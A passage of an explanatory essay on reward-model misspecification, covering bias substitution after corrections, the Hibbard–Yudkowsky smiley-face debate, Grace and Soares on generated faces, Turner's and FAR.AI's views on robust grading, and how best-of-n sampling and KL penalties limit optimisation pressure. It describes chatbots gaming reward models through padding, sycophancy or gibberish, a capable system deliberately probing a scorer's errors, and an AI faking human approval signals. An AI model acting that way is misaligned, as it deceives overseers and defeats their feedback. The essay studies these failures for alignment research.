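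Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although the researchers also found a reason a length penalty might increase it. In about 14,000 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, eight chatbots wrote about 125 fewer characters when they took the person's side. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that correcting one will worsen the other.

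Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can reliably detect this kind of failure. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark results but start from different chatbots. After training, quality improves in two cases, though in one of them another bias also changes. In the third, a new bias appears and quality does not improve. In the fourth, the correction goes too far. The proof holds even if the benchmark uses the true value of every response, because the texts that matter are the ones the chatbot writes after training.

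This proof shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. A test of a published correction for length bias gives a practical example. Across a whole benchmark, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four strong reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. One of the reward models also became 3.6 percentage points less accurate at choosing the best of several answers on a set of mathematics problems.

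One can check for substitution by training or selecting against the corrected reward model and then measuring several features of the resulting text, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve found that the resulting text improved but didn't check it against a stated list of other biases. Like the earlier repairs for identity terms and jargon, this check covers only features that someone has thought to list.

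## Does a fooled scorer show that the concept was not learned?

When a reward model scores gibberish above a good answer, it may never have learned what a good answer is, or its score may make poor use of what it has learned. People were already arguing about this distinction in the 2000s over a smile detector, and again in 2022 over computer-generated faces.

### A detector for happiness

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building these recognizers into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. In today's terms, this would be a reward model for happiness. In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a detector (quoted in Hibbard's 2003 reply). In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky replaced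 the mannequins with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) answered in a public email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that is more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. His formal response, *Reply to AIRisk*, adds that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the difficulty is which pictures the detector counts as happiness, not whether it can tell two pictures apart, which any program can do by comparing their pixels. The training examples do not determine this. Suppose the positive examples are photographs of smiling people and the negative ones show dogs, cats and boats. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of these examples.

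In a later essay, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, counts the possible rules. A black-and-white picture measuring 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule gives each picture a yes or a no, which makes the number of rules:

2^(2^65,536)

Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a million labels subtract only a million from the exponent in the number of possible rules, which hardly changes it. Which of the surviving rules a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule that its design and training favour. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army network that seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He never found a source for the story and says it may not be true. The reward models that recognized correct mathematics partly by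 its boxed answers are a documented case of the same mistake.

Hibbard pointed out that people still agree on most classifications, including what counts as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would pick up this consensus if its training rewarded agreement with people. He also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent, because it required a system clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

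The counting argument shows only that examples alone cannot single out a rule. No real learner treats all the rules as equally likely, and modern networks often generalize to new photographs much as people do. Sometimes they don't, as with toxicity classifiers. "Contains an insulting word" and "insults somebody" fit most toxicity labels about equally well, and the classifiers relied too much on the first.

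Two other parts of Yudkowsky's case do not depend on counting. In his first reply to Hibbard, he argued that a weak AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label them as wrong, and that by the time it can make them, corrections no longer have any effect. He made the same argument in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where the training method appears to work in the early days, and added that greater cognitive power does not in itself prevent the outcome.

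*Magical Categories* also argues that even a perfect smile detector would lead to disaster, because a powerful AI could force people's faces into permanent smiles. But in that case the detector has learned smiles correctly. The mistake was to use smiles as a measure of happiness, which better learning would not fix.

### The most face-like picture

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued the opposite side in 2022 in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She objects that Yudkowsky's boredom example removes a whole component of human values, so it is little evidence about the smaller errors to expect from a system trained on a lot of data. She compares values to faces, which are fragile in the same sense because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But networks trained on photographs do not leave out noses. She shows eight computer-generated faces, which she did not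 select, and all of them look normal, although she recalls once seeing a face made of neon green goo.

Grace compares a person who forgets boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the method changed. She also finds it hard to describe values that are disastrous yet so close to ours that an AI would acquire them after extensive training. Cross and colleagues constructed agents that would meet that description, with a thin spike of value at the worst outcome, but they built the spikes by hand.

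Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that he would pay attention only when the picture that a network scores as the *most* face-like looked human.

Much of the discussion that followed was about which network Soares meant. The website that supplied Grace's faces used a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a real photograph or a generated picture and estimates how likely it is to be real. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and teaches the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. Visitors to the website see only the generator's pictures.

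If the generator's random numbers are all set to their average value, it produces an ordinary human face. Soares seems to have had the other network in mind, or any network that scores pictures by how much they resemble a face. A search for the picture with the highest score could find a very strange one. So Grace's faces are good evidence that a network can learn what faces look like without leaving out anything important, but they aren't evidence that a score for "faceness" would stay accurate when a search maximizes it. Modelling typical examples is much easier than judging every possible picture correctly.

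Which of the two matters more depends on what the system has to do. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one, and the most probable text under a language model may be a single word repeated. To produce something better than typical, a system needs some way to judge quality, but it doesn't have to rely on that judgement alone. Many image generators combine a score for how well a picture matches the request with a model of realistic pictures, which keeps the system from producing nonsense that scores well.

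Mistakes about faces are also easier to catch than mistakes about human values, and they do less harm. Anyone can check a picture of a face at a glance, but the consequences of a plan may be hard to see, and an AI could make a bad plan look good. If one face in a million comes out unrecognizable, a developer can add it to the training data and carry on, whereas a system in charge of something important could do irreparable harm with its first serious mistake.

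People might fail Soares's test as well. Nobody knows which image would most strongly activate the parts of a person's brain that detect faces, and it might look nothing like a face. Even if it did look nothing like one, it would be odd to conclude that people don't know what a face is. So if a scorer's highest-scoring input isn't an example of the concept, that is only weak evidence that the scorer didn't learn the concept.

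### What a model knows and what a score uses

In text, a language model plays the part of the generator and a toxicity classifier or reward model plays the part of the discriminator. One network can supply both, because developers usually make a reward model by giving a language model a new final layer. This layer multiplies the network's internal activations h by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

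score = w · h + b

Suppose h contains just two numbers. The first is 1 if the text includes an insulting word, and the second is 1 if the text insults somebody. A toxicity score might use the weights 3 and 1 with a constant of −2, and pass the result through the logistic function. A plain insult scores 0.88 and a polite remark 0.12. But "you are not an idiot", which includes an insulting word but insults nobody, scores 0.73. With weights of 0 and 4, the plain insult and the polite remark would keep the same scores, while the negated sentence would drop to 0.12.

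If the training data contained only plain insults and polite remarks, the labels would not favour final-layer weights that distinguish an insult from its denial. The network would represent this difference, but the difference would not affect the score. Retraining only the final layer on a few negated sentences would then be enough to fix the error.

In two of the experiments described earlier, the model had the relevant information all along. ArmoRM gave lower scores to explanations that mention stereotypes, and a small add-on reversed this using scores the model already produced. When Wehner and Fritz's language model learned to evade one toxicity probe slightly, new probes trained on its activations were almost as accurate as before. This defence doesn't work for a classifier that only counts words. "You are not an idiot" and "are you not an idiot" have the same word counts, so confusing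 them does show that the classifier has not learned the concept.

Matthew Barnett went further in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that MIRI's writers had expected great difficulty in specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. A developer could describe an outcome and ask the model how good it was. Barnett claimed only that spelling out human values had turned out easier than expected, not that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

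Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to know what people value, and that the hard part was making it act on that knowledge. Their earlier writing only partly supports this. *Magical Categories* calls the real problem "one of communication", by which Yudkowsky meant conveying the boundaries of a concept like "good" when no training data can fully mark them out. If language models can now learn those boundaries well, part of that problem has become easier. But the essay is about what people can convey during an AI's "childhood", before it becomes powerful, so an AI learning the concept after that would not count against the essay.

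Hibbard anticipated some of Barnett's optimism. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he reasons that people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, and that machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. He also notes that an accurate model of the world would include human values, since they are part of the world. MIRI's writers could accept all of this and still ask what would connect a machine's model of human values to its choices.

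One way to make the connection is to use the language model's verdict as a reward, but this raises Soares's question again. GPT-4's good judgement of ordinary outcomes does not show how it would judge outcomes that another system had selected to win its approval. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, many of the texts that fooled one reward model apparently also fooled a language model acting as judge. Barnett's evidence makes it less likely that large models lack the concept, but it does not provide a score that is safe to maximize.

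### Does the score have to survive a search?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it doesn't. His 2022 essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* starts from a common picture of an AI agent, in which one part proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. If the agent searches for the plan with the highest grade, it will favor plans that the grader overrates. The grader would then have to be right about every plan the agent could think of, which Turner considers hopeless. He concludes that nobody should build an agent that way.

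He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares about making plans that his mother would approve of, so he has a reason to look for plans that would merely impress her. The first child's idea of hard work may be vague, and a clever argument might mislead him about it, but he gains nothing by looking for such an argument. An agent like him could have values that give the wrong answer on many strange inputs without acting on those errors. It might even avoid those inputs, as people who know they are easily tempted to gamble stay out of casinos.

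This is a good reply to the claim that a value proxy must be perfect, but it doesn't explain how to produce the first child. Developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores rather than installing care for hard work directly, and the training favours high scores whatever the chatbot comes to care about. FAR.AI's 2023 argument that systems will exploit vulnerable helpers if their training rewards them for it applies at this stage. If some of the chatbot's answers happen to be padded and the reward model overrates them, reinforcement learning makes padding more common, even if the chatbot doesn't know that the reward model exists.

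Turner and FAR.AI can both be right, because Turner is describing what a finished agent looks for and FAR.AI is describing what training selects. What separates them in practice is how many of a reward model's errors training would reach. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards a response y is proportional to:

P(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

P(y) is the chatbot's current probability of writing the response. Suppose the chatbot pads 1% of its answers, and padded answers score 2 points above average. The push toward padding is then 0.02. Suppose also that a piece of gibberish would score 20 points above average, but the chatbot would write it only once in a trillion answers. The push toward the gibberish is 0.00000000002, a billion times weaker. The gibberish would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing at all in 10 million training samples.

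By this reasoning, training easily finds a scorer's common errors but hardly ever finds very rare ones, unless a series of small improvements leads to them. A chatbot can learn padding this way, by making its answers slightly longer each time. It seems that a chatbot could not have learned Zhang and colleagues' gibberish this way, at least not by starting with shorter gibberish, which scored so low that training would usually have steered the chatbot away from it.

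All this assumes the chatbot isn't looking for the scorer's errors itself. A capable system that reasoned about how it would be scored could try unusual answers on purpose, and then P(y) would no longer be tiny. Turner would say that training shouldn't produce a system that wants the score, but one of FAR.AI's doubts is whether reinforcement learning avoids this.

### How training limits the pressure

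Developers don't maximize a reward model's score without limit, and some ways of holding back come with a guarantee. In best-of-n sampling, the system can choose a response only if it appears among the n drafts. For any response y, therefore:

P(y is chosen) ≤ n × Q(y)

Here Q(y) is the original chatbot's probability of writing y. If the chatbot writes something disastrous once in a billion answers, choosing the best of 100 raises this to at most once in 10 million, even if the reward model gives the disaster its highest score. The same bound applies to the total probability of any category of bad answers, but it offers little protection if the original chatbot often produces them.

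Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so developers rely on the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the chatbot that does best on the penalized reward writes each response with probability:

P(y) ∝ Q(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r, and a weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the factor grow faster. Image generators that combine realism with a score work in much the same way. To see which errors the penalty stops, suppose again that the original chatbot pads 1% of its answers, that padding earns 2 extra points, and that all other answers score the same. The table shows how many answers would be padded after training.

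| Penalty strength β | Factor in favour of padding | Padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

Now suppose that a piece of gibberish earns 20 extra points, but the original chatbot writes it with probability e^(−1,000). At β = 0.2, that probability grows by a factor of e^100 and is still practically zero. The penalty therefore protects poorly against errors in text the chatbot already writes now and then, but it protects well against errors in text the chatbot would almost never write, as long as the extra reward is modest. A large enough error would outweigh the improbability, which is why Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty.

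The penalty also holds back unusual answers whether they are good or bad, so developers give up some quality to keep the output near familiar text. This loss may be very small for a chatbot that answers everyday questions, but it could be much larger for a system meant to solve problems no one has solved before, because a good solution may look nothing like the text the original model tends to write.

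Developers can also stop training before quality declines, but they have to be able to tell when the decline begins. The reward model's own score won't show this because it keeps rising, so they need another measure, such as human ratings, that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Stopping early works best if quality declines gradually, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A rare but severe failure could appear while average quality was still rising.

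The third option is to collect fresh labels for what the chatbot now writes and retrain the reward model on them. Hibbard proposed something similar for happiness in 2004, in a passage he quoted in his 2006 email. One set of learning processes would keep relearning how to recognize people and their happiness, guided by people's agreement, while another learned how to act. A detector that keeps learning could correct its mistakes as they appeared. Yudkowsky replied in his second email that this only moved the weakness, because the AI could now produce tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of human approval.

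Networks that generate faces show how well constant relabelling can work. The generator trains against the discriminator but still produces faces, because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest attempts. One participant in the dispute over Grace's post predicted that if the discriminator stopped training and the generator continued, the pictures would soon stop looking human. A reward model that developers leave unchanged while they train a chatbot is like that frozen discriminator.

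But the discriminator's labels are free and always correct, since the program knows which pictures it generated. New labels for a chatbot cost money and depend on people noticing what is wrong with an answer. So retraining helps much more with padding or gibberish, which readers can see, than with a confident answer whose mistake they would miss. Relying on retraining also means assuming that the first bad answers won't do too much harm before they can be corrected. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example was meant to challenge that assumption.
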